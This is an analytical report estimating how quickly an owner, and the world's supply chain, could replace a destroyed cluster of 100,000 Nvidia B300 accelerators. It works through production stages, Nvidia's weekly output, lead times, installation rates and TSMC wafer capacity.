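# How long it would take to replace 100,000 or more destroyed AI accelerators

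## What is destroyed and what counts as replacing it

An AI training cluster is a large group of specialised chips, called accelerators, that work together on one model over a fast shared network. Accelerators include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta use these clusters to train new models and to run finished ones for customers.

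A fire, sabotage or a military strike could destroy such a cluster. Ordinary cloud facilities have already been attacked. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, Iranian missiles and drones hit three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in 2026, and a later attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai. Replacement time matters to the debate on whether sabotage can delay an AI project, because a company may lose its lead if it needs a year to recover but loses little if it needs only two months.

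The standard example from here on is a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B300 accelerators. Nvidia also sells the B300 under the name Blackwell Ultra.

### From the logic die to the cluster

The logic die at the center of an accelerator is the piece of silicon that does the computing. Nvidia's B300 has two, each about as large as a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure, and a fast link between them lets software treat the pair as a single processor. Eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the dies. Each stack contains 12 memory chips, and the eight together hold 288 GB, according to Nvidia. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC joins the dies and memory in one package using a method called CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate). The finished package draws up to 1,400 watts.

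This report counts each package as one accelerator. Nvidia has not always counted this way. In 2025 it named its next rack NVL144, after the 144 logic dies inside, then went back to NVL72, after the 72 packages (Chu, Patel and Nishball 2026, *Vera Rubin*). Readers should therefore check whether a figure of 200,000 "GPUs" refers to packages or dies.

Each board holds two B300 packages and one ordinary processor, Nvidia's Grace CPU, and two boards make a compute tray. The version of the rack that Supermicro (2026) sells holds 18 compute trays and nine trays of switches. The switches connect the rack's 72 accelerators so closely that they behave much like one machine. Each accelerator also has a network connection of 800 gigabits per second to the outside of the rack, and further switches and cables tie the racks together. Nvidia's building block at this level is a group of eight racks with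 576 accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* (2025). The standard example would need about 174 such groups.

| Part | How many go together | In the standard example |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 2 per package | 200,000 |
| HBM stacks | 8 per package | 800,000 |
| Memory chips in the stacks | 12 per stack | 9.6 million |
| Boards | 1 per 2 packages | 50,000 |
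| Compute trays | 1 per 4 packages | 25,000 |
| Racks | 1 per 72 packages | about 1,390 |

Rebuilding the cluster requires boards, switches, cables and cooling plates as well as the 100,000 packages, but the parts that have been hardest to get are inside the packages. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, lists advanced logic dies, HBM and CoWoS packaging as three critical inputs.

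Nvidia's newer accelerator, Rubin, has the same basic design as the B300, with two large logic dies and eight memory stacks. Some of its input and output circuits are on separate small dies, and it also goes into racks of 72. So 100,000 Rubin packages would need as many main dies and memory stacks as 100,000 B300s, though of a newer type. For replacement, the important difference is how much computing each package does.

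### How 100,000 compares with the largest sites

The number of accelerators is a poor measure of size because the chips differ so much in performance. Epoch AI converts counts into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak 8-bit performance of one Nvidia H100, an accelerator from 2022. The 8-bit format is a compact way to represent numbers that is common in AI work. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists a Meta site with 58,300 B300s as 147,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per package. At that rate, the standard example comes to roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents. A Huawei site in the same dataset has about 112,000 accelerators, more than the standard example, but amounts to only 81,000 H100-equivalents.

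In September 2024 a cluster worth 100,000 H100-equivalents was the largest in the world. The record has since doubled about every seven months. The standard example would have held it in the spring of 2025. By late November 2026 it was well down the list:

| Site | H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate | Standard example as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 | 17% |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 25% |
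| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 818,000 | 31% |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 770,000 | 32% |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 769,000 | 33% |

Losing 100,000 B300s would therefore mean losing part of a leading site. At Abilene, it would correspond to two of the eight buildings, which hold about 50,000 accelerators each. It is also close to the size of a single purchase. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* traces that site's growth in successive blocks of 110,000, 110,000, and 220,000 accelerators.

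These estimates come from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts its power figures within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80% of the time. A data center is not necessarily devoted to one training run, according to the same page. An owner may split a site among many jobs and several users, so destroying 100,000 accelerators could stop one large project or slow a dozen small ones.

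### Three goals of replacement

The simplest goal is to replace the destroyed chips with the same number of the same model. For 100,000 B300s, that means making all 200,000 logic dies and 800,000 memory stacks again. The new racks fit the old building, and the software needs no retuning. However, Nvidia is already moving its customers to the next generation. Its Rubin racks have shipped and brought in $20 billion in their first quarter of sales (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). That was still less than a fifth of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-center revenue for the quarter. For now a buyer could hope for either generation, but in a year or so B300s may be harder to find than Rubin chips.

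An owner who cares about computing power can settle for fewer, newer chips. The sum is simple:

new chips needed = old chips lost × (performance of one old chip ÷ performance of one new chip)

Performance is difficult to compare because Rubin improves on the B300 by very different amounts depending on the measure. The table uses Nvidia's published figures for Rubin and the matching ones for the B300. A petaflop is a million billion operations per second. All the computing figures are "dense", meaning they leave out the extra speed Nvidia advertises for data with many zeros.

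| What has to match | One B300 | One Rubin | Rubin packages that replace 100,000 B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit computing | 5 petaflops | 17.5 petaflops | 28,600 |
| Memory speed | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 41,700 |
| 4-bit computing | 15 petaflops | 35 petaflops | 42,900 |
| 16-bit computing | 2.5 petaflops | 4 petaflops | 62,500 |
| Memory capacity | 288 GB | 288 GB | 100,000 |

The number of replacements needed is the largest count among the rows that the owner's work depends on. A training run limited only by 8-bit arithmetic needs about 28,600 Rubins. These contain about 57,000 main logic dies and 229,000 memory stacks, 71% fewer of each than a like-for-like order. A run that still relies on 16-bit arithmetic needs more than twice as many Rubins because, as Chu and colleagues point out, Nvidia widened Rubin's circuits only for the 4-bit and 8-bit formats. If memory capacity is the limit,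 switching to Rubin does not reduce the number of accelerators needed.

Aubrey, a technical marketing director at Nvidia, writes that Rubin trains models with one-fourth as many GPUs, which would suggest a lower count of 25,000. That claim is a projection for one very large model of a favorable design, and it is relative to the earlier Blackwell chip, which has less memory than the B300 and is slower at 4-bit work. The 8-bit count of 28,600 is a safer low figure and matches how Epoch AI measures sites, so this report uses it for the Rubin variant of the standard example, with 62,500 as the cautious alternative.

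The number of accelerators an owner needs as replacements depends on the age of the destroyed ones. On the 8-bit measure, about 11,400 Rubins could replace 100,000 H100s. If the destroyed accelerators were Rubins, the owner would need 100,000 replacements, because no newer Nvidia generation would be available.

Resuming the interrupted work is another goal, and it may require no new chips. During training, a developer regularly saves the state of the model in files called checkpoints. The original Colossus cluster has more than half an exabyte of storage for training data and checkpoints, according to xAI's *Our gigafactory*. If a copy of the checkpoints survives outside the destroyed building, the developer can load it onto whatever machines remain. Otherwise the run has to start over, even if all the accelerators are replaced.

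A model can be held in the memory of very few accelerators. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). A model with ten trillion parameters therefore needs 160 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of about 560 B300s, with more needed for the working data. The owner can thus continue training on a smaller cluster, but more slowly. Suppose the run had 30 days left on 100,000 accelerators when the cluster was destroyed, and the owner can free 50,000 similar ones at other sites. If speed falls in proportion to the number of accelerators, the run would take another 60 days. Waiting for a complete new cluster would be quicker only if it came within 30 days. With 25,000 accelerators, the run would take 120 days, and waiting would be quicker if the new cluster came within 90.

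This makes it hard to estimate a project's delay from the replacement time alone. A company with several large sites might restart its most important training run within days by diverting accelerators from its other work. A company with nearly all its accelerators at one site would have to wait for new ones or rent them.

### The owner's loss and the world's loss

Whichever goal the owner has, it can meet that goal even if the world's stock of accelerators does not recover. Suppose Nvidia fills the owner's order with 100,000 packages it had reserved for other customers. This diversion could give the owner a full cluster long before anyone made any extra chips. The other customers would wait longer, and the world would still have 100,000 fewer accelerators than it would have had without the fire.

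Only production beyond what manufacturers had already planned makes up the loss. If they produce an extra 2,000 accelerators a week, replacing 100,000 takes 50 weeks. If they were already producing all they could, the shortage remains, and replacing one customer's accelerators delays deliveries to others in the queue.

The two losses also differ in relative size. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total computing power at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so the standard example would be about 15% of a fleet that size. It would be a little over 1% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, an estimate cited in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, and the share is now smaller because the world total has grown since. The time until one company has its chips back matters for that company's position in a race. The world's stock matters for whether AI development as a whole would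 slow down, and diverting chips to the company doesn't change that stock.

### The assumption of an intact building

Until the estimates of total replacement time, this report assumes that a powered and cooled building is available, so the time needed to get chips determines how long replacement takes. The building may be the damaged site after repairs, a finished hall at another site, or rented space.

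The assumption favors the owner, because an owner who had to start from bare ground could well have the chips before the building was ready. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reports that the first building at that site took about 16 months from land clearing to full operation, and that the largest sites generally go from empty land to operation in under two years.

Installation is much faster when a building is ready. Epoch AI judges that three months were enough to fill the first Abilene building with 50,000 accelerators, and xAI reports that it doubled Colossus to 200,000 GPUs in 92 days. Both cases suggest that an owner who already has the chips could get 100,000 of them running within months.

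Power could still limit the choice of chip. The 100,000 B300 packages draw up to 140 megawatts, and the complete servers draw about 200 megawatts. A Rubin package can draw up to 2,300 watts, so 100,000 of them at full power would need 230 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers. The 28,600 Rubins that match the old cluster's 8-bit computing would need only 66 megawatts, leaving much of the building's power unused.

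## Production time, waiting time and output rate

If a building is ready, the owner mainly needs to know when the chips will arrive. Sellers quote a lead time, the number of weeks between order and delivery, which consists of production time and waiting time. Production time is how long it takes to make one accelerator, and it changes little from year to year. Waiting time is how long the order is in a queue, and it can grow or shrink by months within a year.

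A buyer of 100,000 accelerators must also consider the output rate, the number of finished accelerators the supply chain delivers each week. Suppose an accelerator takes 24 weeks to make and the factories finish 100,000 a week. A customer at the back of a long queue might still wait a year for its first chip, while another might get chips within a month because the supplier gives it units that are nearly finished.

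### From wafer to running rack

TSMC builds up the B300's circuits layer by layer on a silicon wafer, which usually takes three to four months for the most advanced chips. TSMC or a partner then tests the dies and cuts the wafer apart. The good dies go on to CoWoS packaging and more testing. Server makers build the finished packages into racks, run each rack under load and ship it.

| Stage | Typical weeks | Plausible range | Weeks left when the stage begins |
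|---|---|---|---|
| Making the logic wafer | 14 | 12–16 | 28 |
| Testing and cutting the wafer | 2 | 1–4 | 14 |
| CoWoS packaging, final assembly and testing | 8 | 6–10 | 12 |
| Board and rack assembly, rack testing, shipping | 3 | 2–4 | 4 |
| Installing one rack | 1 | 1–2 | 1 |

The figures for wafer testing and packaging come from the methodology of Epoch AI's dataset on chip components. The rack assembly figure is a rough estimate, since suppliers don't publish one. An accelerator takes about 24 weeks to go from blank wafer to tested package, and about 28 weeks to go from blank wafer to running rack. Memory makers produce the HBM in parallel, so it adds no time unless it arrives late for packaging.

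Epoch AI has published two seemingly conflicting figures for the time between logic die fabrication and accelerator shipment. An earlier data insight puts it at about 16 weeks, while the later methodology uses 10 weeks, with a range of 8 to 14. The later methodology counts a wafer on the day TSMC completes it because the supply estimate is based on TSMC's revenue from shipped wafers.

The two figures can describe the same chip. If a wafer spends 14 weeks in the factory and leaves 10 weeks before shipment, it entered 24 weeks before shipment, and the 16-week point falls near the middle of fabrication. Part of the gap may also come from a revised assumption. The earlier page assumed that half of Nvidia's unfinished units were bare dies, which would fit a pause of about eight weeks between finished die and packaging. The later methodology allows only one to four weeks for that pause.

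The 10 weeks already include the 8 weeks of packaging, so adding the two counts packaging twice. Using 16 weeks as the full production time leaves out about the first half of the wafer's time in the factory.

### The replacement formula

An owner who loses 100,000 accelerators doesn't have to wait for new wafers if a supplier is willing to divert chips that it has already started. The time until the last replacement arrives is then

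T = D + L + N/(sR)

- D is the delay before the owner and the supplier agree on the diversion.
- L is the processing time left for a chip at the point where the supplier diverts it.
- N is the number of accelerators the owner needs.
- R is the weekly output.
- s is the share of that output that goes to the owner.

As a round-number example, if 100,000 accelerators must be replaced (N), output is 100,000 a week (R) and the owner gets a tenth of it (s = 0.1), the owner receives 10,000 accelerators a week and deliveries last ten weeks. If the parties need two weeks to agree and the supplier diverts finished packages that still need four weeks of rack assembly and installation, the total time is T = 2 + 4 + 10 = 16 weeks.

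The next table keeps the two-week decision and varies the other terms. The last three columns give T in weeks.

| Share diverted (s) | Weeks of deliveries | Finished packages (L = 4) | Newly completed wafers (L = 14) | New wafers (L = 28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 26 | 36 | 50 |
| 10% | 10 | 16 | 26 | 40 |
| 25% | 4 | 10 | 20 | 34 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 | 18 | 32 |

Increasing the owner's share of output saves the most time when that share is small. Going from 5% to 10% saves ten weeks, while going from 25% to 50% saves only two. Once the share is large, the stage of production at which chips are diverted to the owner matters more. Even with half of all output, replacing the cluster would take 32 weeks if the supplier had to start from blank wafers.

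The cluster becomes useful before T, the date of the last delivery. In the 16-week case, the first racks are running after about six weeks, and half of the accelerators are in place after 11 weeks.

The share s should include only chips that the owner was not already going to get. A large AI company has orders outstanding at any time. It could send the next 100,000 accelerators to the damaged site, but the sites they were meant for would then be short by the same number.

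For the world's loss, sR is the extra weekly production and L is the full 28 weeks. In the earlier example of 2,000 extra accelerators a week, the 50 weeks of deliveries begin only after the 2-week decision and the 28-week production time, so the total is 2 + 28 + 50 = 80 weeks.

### How many accelerators Nvidia ships in a week

Nvidia doesn't publish its weekly output. For the October quarter it gave neither a shipment count nor an average price for its Rubin systems, according to Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*. The number has to come from revenue, by the method Epoch AI uses for its chip sales data:

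accelerators sold = data-center revenue × share from computing products × share of that from hardware ÷ average price

Epoch AI estimates that computing products make up 80–85% of Nvidia's data-center revenue and networking the rest. It assumes that 95–99% of the computing revenue comes from hardware, and it estimates that a B300 sold in a GB300 system (the version with Nvidia's own processor) brings Nvidia $38,000 to $49,000. The table applies these 2025 inputs to the $107.6 billion of data-center revenue that Nvidia reported for the 13 weeks ended October 25, 2026.

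| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share from computing products | 80% | 82.5% | 85% |
| Share of that from hardware | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Average price | $49,000 | $43,000 | $38,000 |
| Accelerators in the quarter | 1.67 million | 2.00 million | 2.38 million |
| Accelerators per week | 128,000 | 154,000 | 183,000 |

The true range is wider than this. Rubin accounted for $20 billion of the quarter's revenue, and if one Rubin costs twice as much as a B300, the middle estimate falls to about 140,000 a week. It falls further if networking's share of revenue has grown since 2025 or if B300 prices have risen. However, Epoch AI's method may underestimate output by about 15%, since it gave 2.54 million Blackwell accelerators through October 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive had put the number at 3 million.

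A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is therefore 150,000 accelerators a week, with a range of 100,000 to 200,000. This is about as precise as such figures get, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes most of its 90% intervals as spanning a factor of two.

An estimate based on computing power points to the upper half of the range. *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing* (Duprey, 2026) cites Epoch AI's figure of 2.96 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025. Counting each B300 as 2.5 H100-equivalents, that is about 1.2 million packages, or 91,000 a week. Nvidia's data-center revenue grew by 110% between the October quarters of 2025 and 2026, and by somewhat less since the end of 2025. If prices had stayed the same, output would now be a little under 190,000 packages a week.

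An older forecast gives a lower rate. In *NVIDIA's Latest AI GPU Systems Expected To Grow Shipments By 300%*, Zafar reported in 2025 that brokers expected up to 60,000 Nvidia racks in 2026. At 72 accelerators per rack, that averages up to 83,000 accelerators a week. This figure excludes accelerators sold outside racks and is an average over a year in which sales rose steeply.

The standard example of 100,000 accelerators equals half a week to one week of Nvidia's output. If the owner received 10% of that output, replacing them all would take five to ten weeks, plus D and L. Output is still rising. Blackwood reports that Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion next quarter, 12% more than last quarter.

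The result changes for Rubin, because R must be the output of the model the owner wants. Rubin's $20 billion corresponds to about 29,000 packages a week at B300 prices, or 14,000 if each costs twice as much. A 10% share of that output would supply the 28,600 Rubins needed to match the old cluster's 8-bit computing in 10 to 20 weeks. Nvidia's other output is about 125,000 packages a week, and a 10% share of it would supply 100,000 B300s in eight weeks. For now, the fewer, better chips may therefore take longer to arrive. That should reverse as Rubin production grows. At 100,000 Rubins a week, a 10% share would supply 28,600 in under three weeks.

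Output is much smaller for chips that other companies design. Epoch AI estimates that in the first quarter of 2026, Google's suppliers delivered about 441,000 TPUs, or 34,000 a week, and Amazon's suppliers delivered about 390,000 Trainium chips. At that rate, replacing 100,000 TPUs would have taken Google's entire supply for about three weeks.

### How many unfinished accelerators exist

Diversion works only if enough chips are already on their way. A result from queueing theory called Little's law gives the number:

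work in process = output rate × production time

The reasoning is simple. If 150,000 packages leave the supply chain every week and each spent 24 weeks inside it, then the chain must hold 24 weeks' worth of packages, or 3.6 million. With an output of 100,000 to 200,000 a week, the total is 2.4 to 4.8 million. The law also applies to each stage separately:

| Stage | Weeks | Unfinished accelerators at 150,000 a week |
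|---|---|---|
| Making the logic wafer | 14 | 2.1 million |
| Testing and cutting the wafer | 2 | 300,000 |
| CoWoS packaging, final assembly and testing | 8 | 1.2 million |

The standard example is less than 3% of the total and about 8% of the units in packaging. So enough unfinished chips already exist to replace a destroyed cluster, but buyers are already waiting for nearly all of them.

Little's law holds for long-run averages in a steady system, but Nvidia's output is growing. The early stages therefore probably hold more units than the table suggests, because the wafers that TSMC starts in December become packages in late spring, when output should be higher. The units are also not interchangeable, since a half-made B300 die can't be turned into a Rubin.

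The number of GPUs in production can also be estimated from Nvidia's accounts, which listed $8.8 billion of unfinished goods in January 2026. Epoch AI attributes 70–80% of Nvidia's inventory to GPUs, which would be about $6.6 billion of this at the midpoint. Its sales methodology puts the cost of making a B200 at about $6,400. A B300 has another 96 GB of memory, which at $15 per GB raises the cost to about $7,800. At that cost, $6.6 billion corresponds to roughly 840,000 GPUs. The real number was probably higher, because an unfinished GPU has cost less than a finished one.

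That is nine weeks of output at the late-2025 rate. Nvidia's unfinished goods exclude wafers that TSMC is still making, so the law predicts that they should equal about ten weeks of output, which is the time spent on testing and packaging. The two figures agree well, given the rough inputs.

Nvidia's total inventory is larger. It was $31.6 billion at the end of July 2026, or about 17 weeks of sales based on the second-quarter cost of revenue of $24.1 billion (NVIDIA, 2026). This includes materials bought in advance and unsold finished goods.

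Finished stock is the best source of replacements because L is short, but sellers rarely have much of it in a shortage. Export controls created one exception. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI believes were probably meant for China. An H200 has the same 8-bit speed as an H100, so about 250,000 H200s would match the standard example in 8-bit speed. But they would need more space and power, and Nvidia may have sold them since.

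### Why quoted lead times swing

In November 2026, lead times for new orders were 26 to 40 weeks for the B300 and 14 to 26 weeks for the GB300. *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) attributes these figures to Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, via the research firm TrendForce. Existing orders were mostly on schedule.

The GB300 contains the same B300 packages plus a processor, so it can't be quicker to make. A blank wafer takes about 24 weeks to become a tested package, so a GB300 delivered within 14 weeks must contain chips that TSMC started making before the customer ordered. The most likely explanation for the shorter wait is that Nvidia reserves more of its output for GB300 systems.

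Earlier swings in waiting time were larger. In late 2023, H100 buyers waited 8 to 11 months. By February 2024, UBS analysts put the wait at three to four months, and in April the head of Dell's business in Taiwan said it was 8 to 12 weeks. In October 2024, Morgan Stanley analysts reported that Nvidia had sold the next 12 months of supply of its new Blackwell chips.

| Date | Product | Quoted lead time | Compared with 24 weeks of production |
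|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | H100 | 35–48 weeks | 11–24 weeks longer |
| February 2024 | H100 | 13–17 weeks | 7–11 weeks shorter |
| April 2024 | H100 | 8–12 weeks | 12–16 weeks shorter |
| October 2024 | Blackwell | about 52 weeks | about 28 weeks longer |
| November 2026 | B300 | 26–40 weeks | 2–16 weeks longer |
| November 2026 | GB300 | 14–26 weeks | from 10 weeks shorter to 2 weeks longer |

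The H100's lead time fell by more than half a year within about six months, although the chip, TSMC's manufacturing process and the packaging method stayed the same. The queue shrank as TSMC added packaging capacity, until new customers could buy chips that were already well along in production. Making an H100 from start to finish still took more than eight weeks.

A quoted lead time is a poor guide to how long replacement would take because it describes what an ordinary new customer can expect under the seller's current allocation. An owner who joined the queue in late November 2026 would receive the first B300s between late May and early September 2027, and an order for 100,000 could take longer to fill. If Nvidia moved that owner ahead of others, the wait could drop to the remaining processing time plus the weeks of deliveries. At 150,000 a week, a 10% share of finished packages would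 complete the order in about 13 weeks.

### Racks, networking and installation

That 13-week figure holds only if the last stage, server assembly, keeps up. Nvidia sells most of its accelerators to companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which build the servers, or to cloud companies that arrange the assembly themselves. To finish a rack, these firms also need parts such as switches and ordinary server memory.

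The parts arrive in parallel, so assembly can start once the slowest one arrives. If accelerators take 10 weeks to arrive, switches take 12 and server memory takes 16, a rack that needs three weeks of assembly is ready after 19 weeks, even if the accelerators come sooner.

Server memory may be the slowest part to obtain. A GB300 rack has about 17 terabytes of it besides the HBM, so the standard example needs roughly 24,000 terabytes. The companies that make HBM also make most of this memory. According to *Extended Component Lead Times Weigh on General Server Growth* (NewMaxx, 2026), TrendForce found in April 2026 that longer component lead times were holding back sales of general servers. Rack makers compete for some of the same parts, though a buyer of AI racks can usually pay more for them.

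Substrates, the small circuit boards underneath the dies and memory in each package, could also run short. In November 2026 NVIDIA announced agreements with the suppliers Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to support more substrate capacity. A missing substrate would delay a unit earlier, during packaging.

Diverting whole racks avoids much of this problem, since each rack includes its own switches and memory. The owner would still need the network that connects the racks. With one external connection per accelerator, that network would need at least 100,000 links, plus the links between switches. The owner may be able to reuse any part of it that survived the fire.

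New rack designs have also caused delays. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen GB300 AI server mass production might not happen until 2026* reports that early GB200 racks took five to seven working days to install and often crashed. It cites an estimate that Nvidia would ship only 15,000 GB200 racks in a year. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Near 88% in FY2Q26 Data Center Revenue* also attributes slow early shipments to complex assembly. In *NVIDIA Plans to Launch GB300 in 2Q25* (2025), TrendForce expected suppliers to need extra time to test and qualify the GB300.

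Assemblers have since become far more productive. If most accelerators now go into racks of 72, output of 150,000 accelerators a week means about 2,000 racks a week, so 15,000 racks would take less than two months. An owner who chose Rubin would get a newer rack, which is more likely to have early faults.

Installation can also limit the pace. When xAI added 100,000 GPUs to Colossus in 92 days, it installed about 7,600 a week. The first Abilene building filled at about half that speed. A 10% share of Nvidia's output would bring 15,000 a week, twice as many as xAI installed. The delivery term in the formula should therefore use whichever rate is lower:

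T = D + L + N/min(sR, I)

Here I is the number of accelerators the site can install per week. At xAI's pace, the last term is 13 weeks, and the total rises from about 13 weeks to 19. Receiving more than about 5% of Nvidia's output would not shorten the total further.

The pace at Colossus may partly reflect how quickly xAI received its GPUs, so a site with chips waiting could probably go faster. To install 15,000 accelerators a week, crews would have to complete about 210 racks a week. If each rack took a week, they would be working on about 210 at once, by Little's law.

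## Processor wafers from the foundries

Through diversion, the owner can only get chips that TSMC has already started or scheduled. Any accelerator beyond those starts as a blank wafer at a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC is the foundry for both the B300 and Rubin and has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips.

### How TSMC makes a logic wafer

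For each layer, machines in the chip factory (fab) coat the wafer with a thin film and a light-sensitive material. A scanner then projects a pattern onto the wafer through a mask, a plate that works like a stencil. Other machines etch the pattern into the film, clean the wafer and measure the result. The lowest layers form the transistors, and the layers above are the metal wiring.

A chip like the B300 has roughly 80 patterned layers, which take more than a thousand steps in all. Each layer sits on the one below, so TSMC can't speed up a wafer by working on several layers at once. Fourteen weeks for 80 layers is about 1.2 days per layer. Machines probably work on the wafer for less than half of that time. For the rest, it waits for the next free machine in a sealed box with the other wafers in its lot, a group of up to 25.

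The type of machine with the least spare capacity limits a fab's output. If a fab's most advanced scanners can do 100,000 exposures a week and each wafer needs 20, the fab can finish at most 5,000 wafers a week, however many etching machines it has.

To produce more wafers, TSMC needs more scanners and more cleanroom space to put them in. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, names cleanroom space as TSMC's main limit, because the company must finish a building before it can install machines. TSMC's finance chief also described equipment supply as tight on the company's October 2026 earnings call, according to a transcript published by 张 in *台积电法说会*.

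### Wafers needed for 100,000 accelerators

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a formula for turning accelerators into wafers:

wafers = units ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Die yield is the share of dies that work. Packaging yield is the share of packages that pass their final test, and it affects how many wafers are needed because the logic dies in a failed package are lost. For an accelerator with two dies, "dies per wafer" has to mean pairs of dies.

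Epoch AI estimates that each die in the B200, the B300's predecessor, is about 800 mm², and the B300's dies are about the same size. Excluding a 3 mm rim, a 300 mm wafer has about 67,900 mm² of usable area, equal to the area of about 85 dies. Because rectangular dies leave unused space at the edge of a round wafer, a standard approximation gives about 62 whole dies, or 31 pairs.

The yields are less certain. For the B200, Epoch AI uses a die yield of 40–70%, most likely 60%, and a packaging yield of 65–95%. The middle column below uses 85% for packaging because Epoch AI reports that this yield improved through 2025.

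| | Favorable | Middle | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of dies per wafer | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Die yield | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| Packaging yield | 95% | 85% | 65% |
| Finished accelerators per wafer | 20.6 | 15.8 | 8.1 |
| Wafers for 100,000 B300s | 4,900 | 6,300 | 12,400 |

The standard example therefore needs about 6,300 wafers. At Epoch AI's figure of about $17,500 each, they would cost $110 million. The finished accelerators would cost about $4.3 billion, so paying double for the wafers would raise the total by less than 3%.

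It is also a small number for TSMC. The B300 uses a process called 4NP, which belongs to TSMC's 5 nm family. The 3 nm family is newer. TSMC doesn't publish wafer counts by process, so Epoch AI divides the revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer. For the last quarter of 2025, it estimates 576,000 wafers for the 5 nm family and 400,000 for 3 nm. SemiAnalysis put the 3 nm figure at 385,000.

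TSMC finishes 576,000 wafers of the 5 nm family a quarter, or about 6,300 a day. The standard example needs one day's output, or two days' output if yields are unfavorable.

For Rubin, which uses a 3 nm process, the formula gives about 1,800 wafers for the main dies of 28,600 packages. That is probably too low. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 437,000 wafers meant for 3 nm smartphone chips in 2026 could make about 700,000 Rubins, or 6.4 per wafer. At that rate, 28,600 Rubins need 4,500 wafers and the cautious alternative of 62,500 needs 9,800. The difference may come from lower yields on a newer process, or from counting the other 3 nm chips in a Rubin rack, such as processors and switches. Even the higher counts are only one to two days of TSMC's 3 nm output at the late-2025 rate.

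### The AI share of advanced wafers in 2025

AI companies used only a small part of this output in 2025. Epoch AI has published three estimates of the share that went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips. An early estimate was about 12% of advanced logic, compared with more than 90% of CoWoS packaging and HBM. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives about 11%, and the methodology gives about 10%, of which Nvidia accounts for 7.4 percentage points. All three estimates come from the same institute and similar data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

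Epoch AI's *FAQ* attributes the other 90% to companies including Apple and Qualcomm, any unused capacity, and errors in the estimate, so it was not all spare capacity. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four AI designers together.

Logic wafers were easier to get than CoWoS or HBM because phone and PC chips come from the same fabs, so an AI company that wanted more wafers could outbid a phone company. It could hardly do the same for CoWoS or HBM, because nearly all the other buyers were also making AI chips, so it had to wait for new capacity.

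### Is logic still easy to get in late 2026?

Chiam and colleagues argued in March 2026 that logic had become the main bottleneck, largely because every major AI accelerator was moving to 3 nm in the same year. They expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, and TSMC to run its 3 nm lines above nominal capacity in the second half of 2026.

The jump from 10% to 60% overstates the change. Epoch AI counts only accelerator dies, as a share of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers combined. Chiam and colleagues also count networking chips, and they divide by 3 nm wafers alone. A comparable figure for late 2026 might be 35–40%, if the 3 nm and 5 nm families have about equal output and AI takes at least a sixth of the 5 nm wafers. Nvidia's roughly 125,000 non-Rubin packages a week would need about a sixth. The late 2026 share would still be three to four times the 2025 share.

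Later reports agree that wafers are scarce. In September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC's 3nm, 2nm and CoWoS capacity was in short supply and that Nvidia and Apple still dominated the company's allocation. On TSMC's October earnings call, chief executive C.C. Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large and declined to predict whether it would grow, according to 郑 (2026) in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. In a Korean report on the same call, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, 박 (2026) wrote that the company expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

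These reports are about the 3 nm and 2 nm processes, while the B300 needs the 5 nm family. TSMC's revenue from these two groups of processes is developing differently. The 2026 amounts below are based on its total revenue and the percentages in 张's transcript and StorageNewsletter's *TSMC*, and assume that wafers still bring in about 85% of revenue, as they did in late 2025.

| Quarter | 3 nm wafer revenue | 5 nm family wafer revenue |
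|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $8.0 billion | $10.1 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $10.3 billion | $11.3 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $13.1 billion | $11.1 billion |

Revenue from 3 nm rose by about 64% in three quarters. At Epoch AI's 2025 prices, the latest figure would mean 650,000 wafers, but TSMC has probably raised prices, so the true number is probably lower. Revenue from the 5 nm family has stopped growing, partly because TSMC is converting 5 nm machines to make 3 nm wafers. B300 orders therefore face less competition for wafers at the moment than orders for 3 nm chips do, but 5 nm capacity may shrink as Nvidia moves to Rubin.

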